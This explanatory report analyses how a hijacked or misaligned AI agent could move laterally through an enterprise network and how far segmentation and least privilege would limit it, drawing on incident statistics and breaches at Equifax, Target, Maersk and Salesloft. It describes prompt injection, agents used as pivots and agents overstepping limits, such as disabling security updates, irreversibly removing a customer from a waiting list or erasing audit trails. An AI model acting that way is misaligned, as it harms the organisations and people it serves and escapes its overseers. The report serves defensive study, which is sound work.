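# How far a hijacked AI agent could move through an enterprise network

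## Hijacked agents, and what limits their movement

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser, a mailbox or a company's own software. Companies run agents inside their networks and give them passwords and keys. If an outsider hijacks one of these agents, or it departs from its instructions unprompted, what can it reach, and does dividing the network into closed-off parts stop it? These questions are practical because in July 2026 OpenAI agents intruded into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

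Six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a typical AI agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It combines a model with tools, outside data sources and a memory, and it has permission to act on other systems and secret keys or tokens to sign in to them. Keys, tokens and passwords are credentials, which a system accepts as proof of identity. That identity may be an employee's or a service account, which belongs to a piece of software. The agencies find that organisations often grant agents too much permission at the design stage, such as a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. An agent can also have more access than the people who use it. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding assistant that runs on company-wide credentials, so an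 employee with no access to a code repository can have the agent fetch the code.

### Hijacked and misaligned agents

A hijacked agent is one that follows an outsider's instructions, usually after a prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent obeys the text as an instruction. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the fact that developers generally combine their own trusted instructions and the outside material into one input.

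In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that anyone will fix prompt injection outright. Programmers did fix SQL injection, an older attack that smuggled commands into databases through web forms. But a language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from other text. He prefers to see the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security writing, a confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to act on their behalf.

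David C equates the impact of an injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. This is an upper bound rather than a forecast, since he grants that several techniques make an injection less likely to work. If he is right, the agent's permissions determine the most damage an injection can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes much the same view. It examines how much authority untrusted content can trigger, as well as whether a filter can block the planted text.

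A misaligned agent takes actions that its operator did not authorise, without any outsider directing it. The six agencies imagine an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report of a small real case, in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list, which its user had not approved and which it could not undo.

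"Compromised agent" covers both hijacked and misaligned agents. Both have the same permissions, since a database that accepts the agent's key will accept it no matter who chose the agent's goal. They differ in who chooses that goal and in whether anyone outside the company has to stay in contact with the agent. An outsider picks a hijacked agent's target, and will probably want something that is valuable outside the company, such as customer records or money. Stealing data requires a channel out of the company, and steering the agent while it works requires a channel in. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on how agents delegate work to each other, assumes an attacker who can see which actions succeed or fail and can keep influencing the agent for a whole session. But the planted text may also contain all the instructions for the job, in which case the outsider can leave the agent to run on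 its own.

A misaligned agent has no outside controller, and its goal develops from the task it already has. A firewall that blocks unknown outside addresses would still stop it from sending data to them, but there would be no controller to cut off. Nobody is choosing valuable targets for the agent, though, and much of what it does may harm only one person, such as whoever is next on a waiting list.

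### Movement inside a small company

An imaginary firm sells laboratory glassware. Its network includes laptops for its forty employees, a sales server with the customer records, an accounts server with the payroll, some warehouse machines and a store of backups. One AI agent handles customer support from its own machine. It reads incoming mail, looks up orders and writes notes into customer records. At nine on a Monday morning, it reads an email containing a planted instruction and follows it.

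Suppose an agent is hijacked at 9.00 on Monday and gets into a warehouse machine at 9.20. This is lateral movement, which means going from the first system entered to others inside the same organisation or its connected services. MITRE, the US non-profit whose ATT&CK catalogue classifies intruders' methods, notes that intruders often pass through several systems and accounts before they reach the one they want. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from CrowdStrike, a security company, defines breakout time as the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system, which here is twenty minutes. Google Cloud, whose Mandiant unit investigates breaches, counts dwell time from compromise to detection, so if an administrator notices the intrusion at 9.00 on Thursday, the dwell time is three days.

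Whether the agent reaches the warehouse depends partly on how the firm has laid out its internal network. Attackers who get past a guarded outer edge move on unhindered, according to Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) in *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US standards institute's guide to networks that don't trust a machine just because of its location. Segmentation limits this movement by dividing a network into parts, with rules on which connections may cross between them. The glassware firm could put accounts in one segment and sales in another. The US National Security Agency's *Advancing Zero Trust Maturity Throughout the Network and Environment Pillar* (2024) would similarly keep an IT employee out of the accounting department's part of the network.

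Microsegmentation divides a network down to single machines or applications and blocks every connection that no rule allows. The support agent's machine might then be able to contact the sales server but not a salesman's laptop. According to CISA (2025), the US agency that helps protect civilian government networks, microsegmentation leaves fewer points open to attack, reduces lateral movement, and gives a better view of activity in each small group of machines.

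Segments still need some connections to systems outside them, however. Nearly every segment has to contact the identity provider, which checks who is signing in, and some may also need to contact a package server, which distributes software, or the system that builds the firm's website. Systems that many segments are allowed to contact are called shared services, and an agent that gains control of one has a permitted connection to many other parts of the network.

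While segmentation restricts connections, least privilege restricts each identity to the access its task needs. The support agent, for example, can look up an order but cannot change a price. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a trade-off in which broad access to tools helps an agent finish its tasks but increases the damage from a single injection, while narrow access reduces the agent's exposure but also reduces its autonomy and adds overhead. Planted text can still steer an agent that has narrow credentials, but the credentials limit where the agent can go. The reach of a starting point, which security people often call the blast radius, is all the systems and data that someone can read or change from there.

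### Three routes from one system to the next

The simplest route is a permitted network connection. On an undivided network, the support agent's machine can connect to the payroll server, and the agent may get in if that server has an unpatched flaw or requires no password. If the firm puts payroll behind a boundary and writes no rule letting the agent's machine through, the agent can't reach the server from that machine, even if the flaw remains.

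A hijacked agent can also move by using a credential that another system accepts. Suppose the firm rents its accounting software from an online supplier whose system accepts the same key that the agent uses for customer records. The agent can reach that system over ordinary web traffic, which the firm permits because its staff need it, and no internal barrier blocks the way. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's yearly account of the breaches it investigates (Kutscher, 2026), reports that human intruders moved between companies this way, using keys and tokens stolen from software suppliers to enter the systems of the suppliers' customers.

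A narrower credential reduces what a hijacked agent can reach, but an attacker can still misuse the access that remains. Rose and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a human resources employee's account and computer. A well-built system still blocks the attacker from anything the account isn't authorized to access, but the attacker may be able to open the employee database because the employee needs it for work.

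The least familiar route is content that one agent writes and another reads. The support agent writes a note into a customer record. That night a second agent, in accounts, reads the customer records to prepare refunds and mistakes part of the note for an instruction to pay. The support agent never contacts the accounts server and has no credential for it. The accounts agent uses its own key, over its own permitted connections. The same route works against an ordinary program, with no language model, if it runs whatever code it finds in a shared folder.

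*AI agents as attack pivots* (Schneider, 2026) describes movement through agents as a third class of lateral movement, alongside the network and identity classes. Schneider is a security consultant, and his main real-world case is a software supply-chain compromise from February 2026. He considers the objection that an agent signs in with credentials, so this is just credential abuse. He answers that the attacker never obtains a credential, and instead manipulates software that already holds one. The distinction seems right for defenders, since a company looking for stolen credentials would find none.

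Using a hijacked agent to move through a network is only partly new. MITRE's catalogue already has entries for tainted shared content, where an intruder adds malicious code to a shared drive or code repository for others to open, and for phishing mail sent from inside the organisation. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing a task on the attacker's behalf. Language models make it possible to trick software with ordinary prose, which previously worked only on people.

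Schneider also divides movement differently. He classifies it from the outsider's position, so everything a hijacked agent does with its own credentials counts as one kind. From the agent's position, signing in to the online accounting software is movement by credential, and only the note that influences the accounts agent is movement by content. Classifying from the agent's position is more useful for judging network isolation, because different measures stop the two kinds of movement.

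Segmentation directly restricts only network connections, but it also indirectly limits the use of credentials and the sharing of content. A key to the payroll server is useless from a machine that cannot reach the server, and two agents that share no data store have nowhere to leave each other notes. These limits don't apply where the firm permits a connection, and it has to permit the connections its agents need for their work.

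An attack can also combine these routes. In one scenario from the six agencies, an outsider takes over a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent. The agent keeps using permissions that nobody has rechecked since start-up, and because the agents' environments are poorly segmented, the outsider moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Better segmentation would have hindered that last step, but it would not have restricted the account functions that the support agent could already use.

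### What would count as an answer

The easiest measure to define is reach, the number of systems the agent could get into. In an invented example, the hijacked support agent could get into 20 of the glassware firm's systems on an undivided network. It could get into 12 of them only through open network connections that the firm does not need, and into the other 8 by using credentials or content over connections that the firm must permit. Segmentation closes off the 12, which reduces the agent's reach by 60 per cent.

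Now suppose the firm gives the agent a key to the console that administrators use to manage machines, a shared service that controls 10 of those 12 systems. The segmentation has not changed, but it now keeps the agent out of only 2 systems, so the share it removes from the agent's reach falls to 2/20, or 10 per cent. A system is safe from the agent only if every route to it is closed. Researchers can make such counts fairly cleanly in a cyber range, a test network built for running attacks safely. A real company would first need a full inventory of how data flows through its network, and the NSA places such an inventory at its most advanced maturity level.

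The harm a hijacked agent does depends on how fast it spreads and how soon someone detects and stops it. An agent that could get into 20 systems in a week does much less harm if an administrator switches it off within the hour. Walls between systems may both slow the spread and speed up detection, since they can force the agent to take a detour and a refused connection can leave a record. David C likewise suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries.

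The usual timing measures don't suit hijacked agents well, though. Breakout time measures how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to another, but the support agent had access to the mail and the customer records before anyone hijacked it. Its first move may be a routine step that takes seconds. Detection may also be slower because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate.

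Severity depends on whether the agent reads, changes or destroys what it reaches. CAISI's test tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Its staff caution against ignoring the worst task because its success rate is low. *Bounded Agents* lists the audit trail as an asset to protect, along with documents and customer records. An agent that can erase the audit trail stays undetected for longer.

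Reading is the mildest of the three as long as the data stays inside the network, but a leaked customer list can't be taken back. A changed bank account number costs the glassware firm money until a clerk spots it. The harm from deletion depends on what else survives. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 went after backups and the systems that manage them, which left victims to pay or rebuild. In a count of the systems an agent can reach, the firm's backup store is only one of 20, but an agent that could delete both it and the sales server might put the firm out of business.

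## Incident statistics on how fast and how long human intruders move

Companies that discover an intruder often hire an outside firm to investigate. Several of these firms publish yearly statistics from their cases on how quickly intruders move through company networks and how long they stay. The figures are a useful baseline for hijacked agents because they show how much time defenders have had to respond to human intruders.

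Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks during 2025. Hours are an imprecise measure of sample size, since one long espionage case may take as many as a dozen small ones. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases that its response team, Unit 42, worked on between October 2024 and September 2025. The clients ranged from organisations with fewer than 50 staff to some with more than 100,000. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 per cent of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. CrowdStrike, which sells software that monitors its customers' machines, reports an average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025.

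The four companies time different stretches of an intrusion:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | First compromise | Detection | Median 14 days | Mandiant |
| Dwell time | Start of the attack | Detection | Median 3 days | Sophos |
| Breakout time | First access | First move to another system | Average 29 minutes | CrowdStrike |
| Time to the account directory | First access | First attempt on the directory | Median 3.4 hours | Sophos |
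| Time to data theft | First compromise | Confirmed theft | Median 2 days | Palo Alto Networks |
| Hand-off | First group's access | Second group's access | Median 22 seconds | Mandiant |

### How long intruders stay

The median dwell time in Mandiant's data rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Much of the increase seems to come from a change in the mix of intruders. Espionage groups made up 16 per cent of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8 per cent, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 per cent. Espionage groups try to remain unnoticed, and their median dwell time was 122 days. The median was also 122 days for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. More cases of these two kinds could raise the overall median by three days even if no kind of intruder stayed longer than before.

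A median is also little help in judging how long the longest cases last. Suppose a firm investigates nine breaches, with dwell times of 1, 2, 3, 5, 14, 30, 122, 200 and 393 days. The median is 14 days and the mean is 86. If the longest breach had lasted a thousand days, the median would still be 14. The 393-day figure is the actual average dwell time in Mandiant's cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that gives intruders lasting access to network equipment and other systems where ordinary monitoring software doesn't run.

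Organisations found the first evidence of a breach themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43 per cent, and an outside party told them in 34 per cent. According to a summary on longform.social, the median dwell time was nine days for breaches organisations found themselves and 25 days for those an outside party reported.

In the remaining 14 per cent, the attacker told them. This share rises to 44 per cent in ransomware cases, where the intruder locks the victim's files and then demands payment. Victims in those cases noticed the intrusion themselves slightly less often than that. A dwell time of three days could therefore mean that an administrator spotted a strange login, perhaps before the company had lost much, or that staff found a ransom note after the files were locked.

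Sophos reports that data left the network about 79 hours into an attack and that detection came less than two hours later. Attackers also launched 88 per cent of the ransomware outside business hours. Dwell time therefore depends partly on how well defenders watch their networks and partly on how soon attackers finish. An outsider who hijacks the glassware firm's support agent to copy customer records has no reason to announce the theft, at least until there is something to sell back. The median dwell time is probably too short an estimate for that kind of theft, because it includes many cases in which attackers revealed themselves with a ransom note.

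### How fast they spread

CrowdStrike's average breakout time of 29 minutes was 65 per cent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The quickest breakout took 27 seconds. A few slow cases can raise an average considerably, so the typical breakout may be quicker than 29 minutes. More importantly for network isolation, the average includes only intruders who reached a second system. It excludes anyone a firewall confined to the first machine, so it doesn't measure how often barriers stop intruders.

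In the glassware example, the hijacked agent got into a warehouse machine after 20 minutes, and an administrator noticed three days after the hijack. The breakout time of 20 minutes is how long anyone had to keep the agent out of the warehouse, and the dwell time of three days is how long the agent had in total to read and change things. If the administrator had noticed on Tuesday instead of Thursday, the agent would have done less damage but would still have reached the warehouse. The gap is much larger in the published figures, where the dwell time of 14 days is about 700 times the breakout time of 29 minutes, although the two numbers come from different companies' cases.

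An intruder's second system may be of little value, so Sophos times a more serious step, the first attempt on Active Directory. Many companies use this central Microsoft directory of accounts to decide who may sign in to which Windows machine. The median time to reach this step was 3.4 hours, down from 11 hours in the previous edition, Sophos (2025), where Sophos noted that the first attempt often succeeds. The median time from that attempt to detection grew by 16 per cent. An intruder who controls this shared service can create accounts with broad access, and internal boundaries may then let those accounts through.

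Intruders can also steal data early in an intrusion. In the fastest quarter of Unit 42's cases from 2025, they took data within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes in 2024. Palo Alto Networks describes this as a fourfold increase in speed, but it reflects a change in quite a small share of cases. In 2024, 19 per cent of intruders took data within an hour, so between 19 and 25 per cent did so within 72 minutes. In 2025 that share was 25 per cent, an increase of at most six percentage points. The median of two days better describes an ordinary intrusion, but a company has to be able to withstand data theft within 72 minutes.

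Criminals often divide the work, with one group getting into many companies by crude means, such as malicious advertisements, and another using that access for ransomware. The median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off to the second fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, the shortest interval in these statistics. Kutscher explains that the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, where it might once have sold the access on an underground market. The 22 seconds is therefore the time software takes to install other software, not a measure of how fast a person moves through a network. Mandiant notes that the second group can use its foothold whenever it likes, so the damage may come much later.

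The drop from eight hours to 22 seconds still matters to defenders, who no longer have time to clean up a minor infection before a more dangerous group arrives. But it applies only to intrusions that pass from one group to another. An earlier compromise was the way in for 10 per cent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated and for 30 per cent of the ransomware cases.

### Thefts that involve no movement

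Some of the fastest thefts have no breakout time. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes two criminal groups that telephone employees and direct them to a fake sign-in page. One employee's sign-in gives the caller access to all the online software that employee uses, such as mail and document storage. One group, which CrowdStrike calls SNARKY SPIDER, went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. It did not need to move to a second machine or gain extra privileges, so segmenting the company's internal network would not have helped.

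CrowdStrike also gives a minute-by-minute account of an attack that defenders stopped. Its staff spotted the intruder four minutes after the telephone call, when the intruder registered a new device to the account. They warned the customer at ten minutes, and the customer had removed the intruder by nineteen, before any data left. That response was very quick by the standards of this field, but it would have been too slow against a thief who needs five minutes.

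The glassware firm's support agent starts in much the same position as the caller with a stolen sign-in, and anyone who hijacks it to get the customer records can skip lateral movement.

### Excessive trust

Unit 42 found that weaknesses in how companies manage identities played a material part in almost 90 per cent of the cases it investigated. The intrusions touched identity systems in 89 per cent of cases and the network in 50 per cent. These categories overlap, and an intrusion that touches the network hasn't necessarily crossed an internal boundary. Still, the figures suggest that credentials are at least as important a route as open network connections. CrowdStrike's figures for 2025 are consistent with this, since 82 per cent of its detections involved no malicious software and intruders often used valid credentials and approved connections between online services.

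Palo Alto Networks calls access "excessive trust" when it is too broad or outlasts its purpose. Its investigators saw intruders gain privileges through old roles that nobody had retired and service accounts with more permissions than they needed. The company also analysed more than 680,000 cloud identities, including users, roles and services, and found that 99 per cent had excessive permissions, some unused for 60 days or more.

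An identity with one unnecessary permission counts the same in the 99 per cent figure as an identity that could delete every backup, so the figure can't be used to estimate reach. It does show that hardly any of these organisations had fully implemented least privilege, and an agent with a service account will probably have excess permissions too. Unit 42 has already found AI assistant accounts that companies had set up with broad access by default.

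### Problems with the data

These cases are not a random sample, because companies tend to call a response firm when a breach looks serious and they can afford the help. Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that its cases may lean towards larger organisations with more mature security, and that it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends. Response firms may never hear about intruders who get no further than the first machine, which makes intruders look more successful than they are. Stays also look shorter than they are, because undiscovered intrusions have no recorded dwell time.

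The mix of customers also affects the results. Sophos' median dwell time fell from four days to two in its 2025 edition, which SecurityBrief UK attributes to Sophos including customers who pay it to monitor their systems. In the 2026 edition, Sophos reports a median of three days and calls this a decrease, although the previous figure was two. The 2026 median is two days for monitored customers and five for organisations that used the incident response service. Sophos presents this difference as a benefit of monitoring. That is probably partly right, but a monitoring team can also open a case over an early warning that an unmonitored company would never have noticed.

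The date of first access is often uncertain. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, so if an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the records of their arrival are gone. Sophos found some firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and others for only 24 hours. Investigators who measure dwell time from the earliest surviving trace will therefore underestimate it. In 42 per cent of Sophos's cases, investigators could establish that the attacker had used somebody's credentials but not how the attacker got them. Sophos also excluded cases that it couldn't clarify sufficiently, so its sample presumably over-represents companies that keep good records.

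Verizon compiles incident data from almost a hundred contributors, but its *DBIR 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) reports that specific details of an incident are often missing because of a "culture of secrecy" and because investigations are hard. Collecting more cases doesn't solve this if they all lack the same facts.

All four companies with timing figures sell security products or services, so reporting alarming speeds can help their business. CrowdStrike's threat hunting report ends with several pages of product descriptions, and Palo Alto Networks advises its readers to consolidate their network security onto a single platform, a kind of product it sells. Still, not all of the companies exaggerate the threat. Sophos publishes a redacted version of its data, and it verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker in the year's cases, a fake video that a victim reported promptly. Mandiant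 likewise did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Palo Alto Networks attributes more of the increase in theft speed to AI, but comparing two years' speeds can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. The figures therefore mostly describe human intruders.

None of these timing figures compares segmented networks with unsegmented ones, which is the most important gap for judging network isolation. The figures can suggest how long a barrier would have to hold before anyone noticed the intruder, but not how many barriers held.

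### Which human intruder does a compromised agent resemble?

A ransomware gang is a poor match for a company's own agent, which the company deployed on a machine it knows about. The gang starts outside the company, has to acquire credentials and privileges, and eventually reveals itself to get paid. An espionage group is a closer match because it prefers to blend in with ordinary administrative work, but it also has to break in first and often hides in equipment that nobody monitors.

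Of the groups in these statistics, the North Korean IT worker is the closest match to a hijacked AI agent. The company gives him a laptop, an account and permission to use its systems, and he does the job he was hired for. Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026), a post by a firm that investigates employment fraud, says that some of these workers are among their employers' top performers. Verizon's data included around 15,000 stolen identities that North Koreans used to get remote jobs, according to Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). CrowdStrike attributes 44 per cent of intrusions against technology companies to one North Korean group that places such workers, although the group also attacks companies in other ways.

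Like a hijacked agent, such a worker leaves logs that look legitimate, so a security team has to notice him doing something slightly wrong with access he is supposed to have. This may be why the median dwell time for these workers is as long as it is for spies. AI agent activity now generates 2.5 times as many leads for CrowdStrike's threat hunters as human activity does, which CrowdStrike says makes it harder to tell malicious behaviour from expected behaviour.

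But 122 days would be a poor estimate of a hijacked agent's dwell time. The fraudulent worker deceives his employer from the day he applies, so the figure presumably includes months in which he does little except ordinary work. An agent may work normally for a year, then read one planted email and follow its instructions for ten minutes. If nobody notices until a customer complains months later, the recorded dwell time will be months, even though the agent was under outside influence for only those ten minutes. The published figures don't separate the time until detection from the time spent doing harm.

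The IT worker also has reason to be patient, because a reckless theft would cost him his job and salary. Someone who hijacks an agent has no salary to protect and may be happy to use the agent once, as quickly as possible. The telephone thieves are therefore a better comparison for speed. They also start with access to valuable data and want to take it before anyone reacts, and an agent could copy data at least as fast as they do.

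In some ways, a hijacked agent is easier to defend against than a fraudulent worker. The worker can lie in a video call, and dismissing him takes a manager and some paperwork. A company can revoke an agent's key immediately and, if it has set the system up to do so, record each of the agent's tool calls and the text that prompted them. But an employer has some chance of catching the worker's false identity at the interview, or of noticing that his laptop is in a "laptop farm", a house where a local accomplice keeps many such machines running. These checks won't catch a hijacked agent, because it really is the agent the company thinks it is.

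The comparison is weakest for a misaligned agent, which, unlike the IT worker, doesn't serve someone outside the company. It is more like a loyal employee who disables security updates because they keep interrupting his work. A company usually has little reason to call in Mandiant over something like that, so the statistics probably contain few such cases.

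## Human breaches in which internal barriers failed or held

Unlike the response firms' statistics, official inquiries and victims' own accounts of single breaches often show which barriers an intruder met. They usually also give dates and list what the intruder reached. Four breaches have unusually good public records: those at Target, a US retailer, in 2013; at Equifax, a US credit bureau, and Maersk, a Danish shipping company, in 2017; and at customers of Salesloft, a US software supplier, in 2025. CISA has also published accounts of its red teams, which attack an organisation's network at its request and report the weaknesses they find.

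Internal barriers failed in these cases in four ways:

- No internal barriers: any machine can connect to almost any other.
- Barriers with exceptions: a boundary exists, but a permitted connection leads through it.
- Credentials valid everywhere: the intruder holds a key that most machines accept.
- A trusted shared service: the intruder controls a system that many others already let in.

One breach can involve several of these. Segmentation directly addresses a lack of internal barriers, but it does little to stop an attacker from using a stolen key that an outside service accepts.

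### No internal barriers

Equifax is the clearest case of internal barriers failing. The company, which compiles people's financial histories into credit reports, ran an online portal where people could upload documents to dispute errors. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, attackers entered through a flaw in the portal's software two months after a government agency had publicised it, and began extracting data on 13 May 2017. The portal had three databases, but the attackers found unencrypted usernames and passwords that gave them access to 48 unrelated ones. They ran about 9,000 queries and took personal information on at least 145.5 million people in the United States.

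Equifax officials told GAO that the attackers could reach databases beyond the portal's own because nothing isolated the databases from one another. A boundary around the portal's three databases would have kept the attackers out of 48 of the 51 they reached (94 per cent). The share of people protected could be higher or lower, because databases hold different numbers of records.

Storing the passwords unencrypted was a separate failure. With encryption, the attackers could still have connected to the 48 databases but would have needed another way to sign in. Segmentation would have blocked those connections, making the passwords useless from the portal. Either measure might have contained the breach, so segmentation was perhaps not the only sufficient remedy.

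The attack lasted about 76 days. Equifax's device for inspecting network traffic missed all of it because a digital certificate had expired before the attack began, so encrypted traffic passed through unread. When an administrator renewed the certificate in late July, signs of the intrusion appeared at once, and Equifax took the portal offline the next day. GAO dates the expiry to about ten months before the breach, whereas the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) gives a lapse of 19 months.

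GAO relied largely on what Equifax told it and did not test the company's controls. The House committee's Republican staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents and interviewed three former employees. Their report, quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*, also lists the lack of segmentation among the reasons the attackers could remove so much data.

Thieves used the account of a refrigeration contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, to get into Target's network and went on to reach its cash registers. The contractor had remote access for billing and project management. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the thieves first entered the network on 12 November 2013. They began testing their malware on a few registers on 15 November and had installed it on most of them by 30 November. They began taking data out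 on 2 December. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December and shut the thieves out on 15 December, 33 days after they first entered. By then they had taken the details of some 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

Nobody has publicly established how the thieves got from the contractor's account to the registers. The Senate staff worked from press reports and outside analyses. Their best evidence on this point came from a former member of Target's security team, who thought the billing portal was probably not fully isolated from the rest of the network.

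Days after the breach, Target hired Verizon to test its network, and KrebsOnSecurity (2015), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, obtained leaked documents describing the results. Verizon's consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the checkout registers. In one test, they took over a deli meat scale and used it to communicate with registers in a different store. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the documents were genuine. If they are, the network had direct routes to the registers, although the thieves may have used another.

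A meat scale doesn't need to connect to a cash register in another store, so segmentation could have closed that route without disrupting the business. Segmentation alone would probably not have been enough. Verizon's team cracked 86 per cent of Target's 547,470 passwords within a week and gained the powers of a domain administrator, who controls the accounts and machines on a company's Windows network. Registers need a permitted connection to receive software, and an intruder with those powers could have tried to send malicious software over it.

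Even so, closing the other routes would have forced the thieves onto a few paths that Target could watch. Target might still not have noticed them. Its monitoring software reportedly raised urgent alerts on 30 November and around 2 December, as the thieves installed the programs that carried the data out, and the security staff did not act on them.

In September 2013, two months before the thieves got in, an outside assessor certified that the part of Target's network that handled payment cards met the card industry's security standard. Such a certificate is weak evidence that a company's internal boundaries would stop an intruder.

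### Barriers with exceptions

Some organisations have internal boundaries that let too much through. In an assessment CISA published in November 2024, its red team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a web server on which an earlier security tester had left a means of remote access. The server was in a perimeter segment, a buffer zone between the internet and the internal network that is meant to contain an intruder who takes over a public server. But the firewall behind it was too permissive, and the team went on to take over the organisation's central account directory and several sensitive business systems. The organisation found traces of the team's early activity but was slow to act on them.

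The NSA and CISA included a lack of network segmentation in their October 2023 list of the ten misconfigurations that their teams most often find in large organisations. Default settings, badly kept passwords and weak multi-factor login are on the same list. The list doesn't give the share of networks that have each problem.

Better segmentation can remove an exception that nobody needs. Suppose the glassware firm puts its accounts server behind a boundary, then opens a connection from the support agent's machine so that a consultant can move some old invoices. The consultant leaves and the connection stays open. A yearly review of the rules would catch this, but it would not remove a connection that the business relies on, such as the one Target's contractor used to send in its bills. With a connection like that, a firm can only limit what someone can do after getting through it.

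### Credentials valid everywhere

NotPetya was a destructive program that spread from machine to machine without human direction. US intelligence attributed it to Russia, which was aiming at companies that did business in Ukraine. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), traces the program's entry into Maersk to a single computer in Odessa that ran Ukrainian tax software. The attackers had tampered with the software's updates.

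Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, told a conference in 2019 that NotPetya infected 55,000 user machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, after which it "basically ran out of things to infect" (Computer Weekly, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*). The average criminal intruder tracked by CrowdStrike takes about four times as long, 29 minutes, to reach a second machine.

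The attack spread too fast for any human response to keep up. Steinberg and colleagues report that staff took about two hours to disconnect Maersk's global network, though Banks later put it at six to eight hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The attack paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports and destroyed about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications. Rebuilding the servers and PCs took ten days. Full recovery took about two months according to Steinberg and colleagues, and three according to Banks.

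People who have studied the case disagree on which missing barrier mattered most. Steinberg and colleagues emphasise segmentation, concluding that the damage would have been far smaller if the machines had not all been on one network. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a redesign of the network's security, but the company never carried it out because such improvements didn't count towards the IT executives' pay.

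Banks puts more weight on a credential. A domain administrator had signed in to the server that ran the tax software the day before the attack, and NotPetya picked up that administrator's credential, which worked across the company. Maersk had installed the patch for the best-known flaw that NotPetya used, but the patch made little difference. Banks guesses that the attack would have hit 400 to 500 machines, a reduction of 99 per cent, if nobody had held permanent administrator rights. He made this guess while recommending a measure that Maersk had since adopted. Sekurak, a Polish security site, quotes another insider, Gavin Ashton, who thinks segmentation would have slowed the spread but that the fundamental failure was the management of privileged access.

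Both views have some merit. Two laptops in different countries seldom need to connect to each other, and blocking those connections would have closed most of NotPetya's routes. But segmentation has to leave open the connections to the domain controllers, the servers that hold a Windows network's account directory, and an administrator's credential might well have worked over those.

A delay could still have saved many machines. If internal boundaries had stretched the seven minutes to seven hours, with machines falling at a steady rate, disconnecting everything after two hours would have saved about 70 per cent of them. A shutdown that took seven hours would have saved none. How much such a delay helps therefore depends on how quickly the company can react, and against software that spreads by itself, the reaction probably has to be automatic too.

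Maersk drew this conclusion too and installed a system that disconnects a suspicious machine before contacting its owner. When a related program called Bad Rabbit later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it did not spread further. Banks credits the new system but acknowledges that the two attacks were not identical.

### A trusted shared service

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, an online service that stores customer records. For each connection, Salesloft held a token that Salesforce accepted. In 2025 an intruder stole these tokens. They worked without the chat agent, so the intruder did not have to hijack it.

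According to Salesloft's own account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder was in its account at GitHub, a service that stores program code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) attributes the move into the cloud to Salesloft's practice of keeping keys to its cloud systems in the code account, so anyone who controlled that account could also get into the cloud.

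The intruder then exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder did not need to enter any customer's internal network, because Salesloft, Salesforce and the stolen data were all outside it. SpecterOps suspects that most customers saw Drift as another approved app and never realised that their security now depended on Salesloft's.

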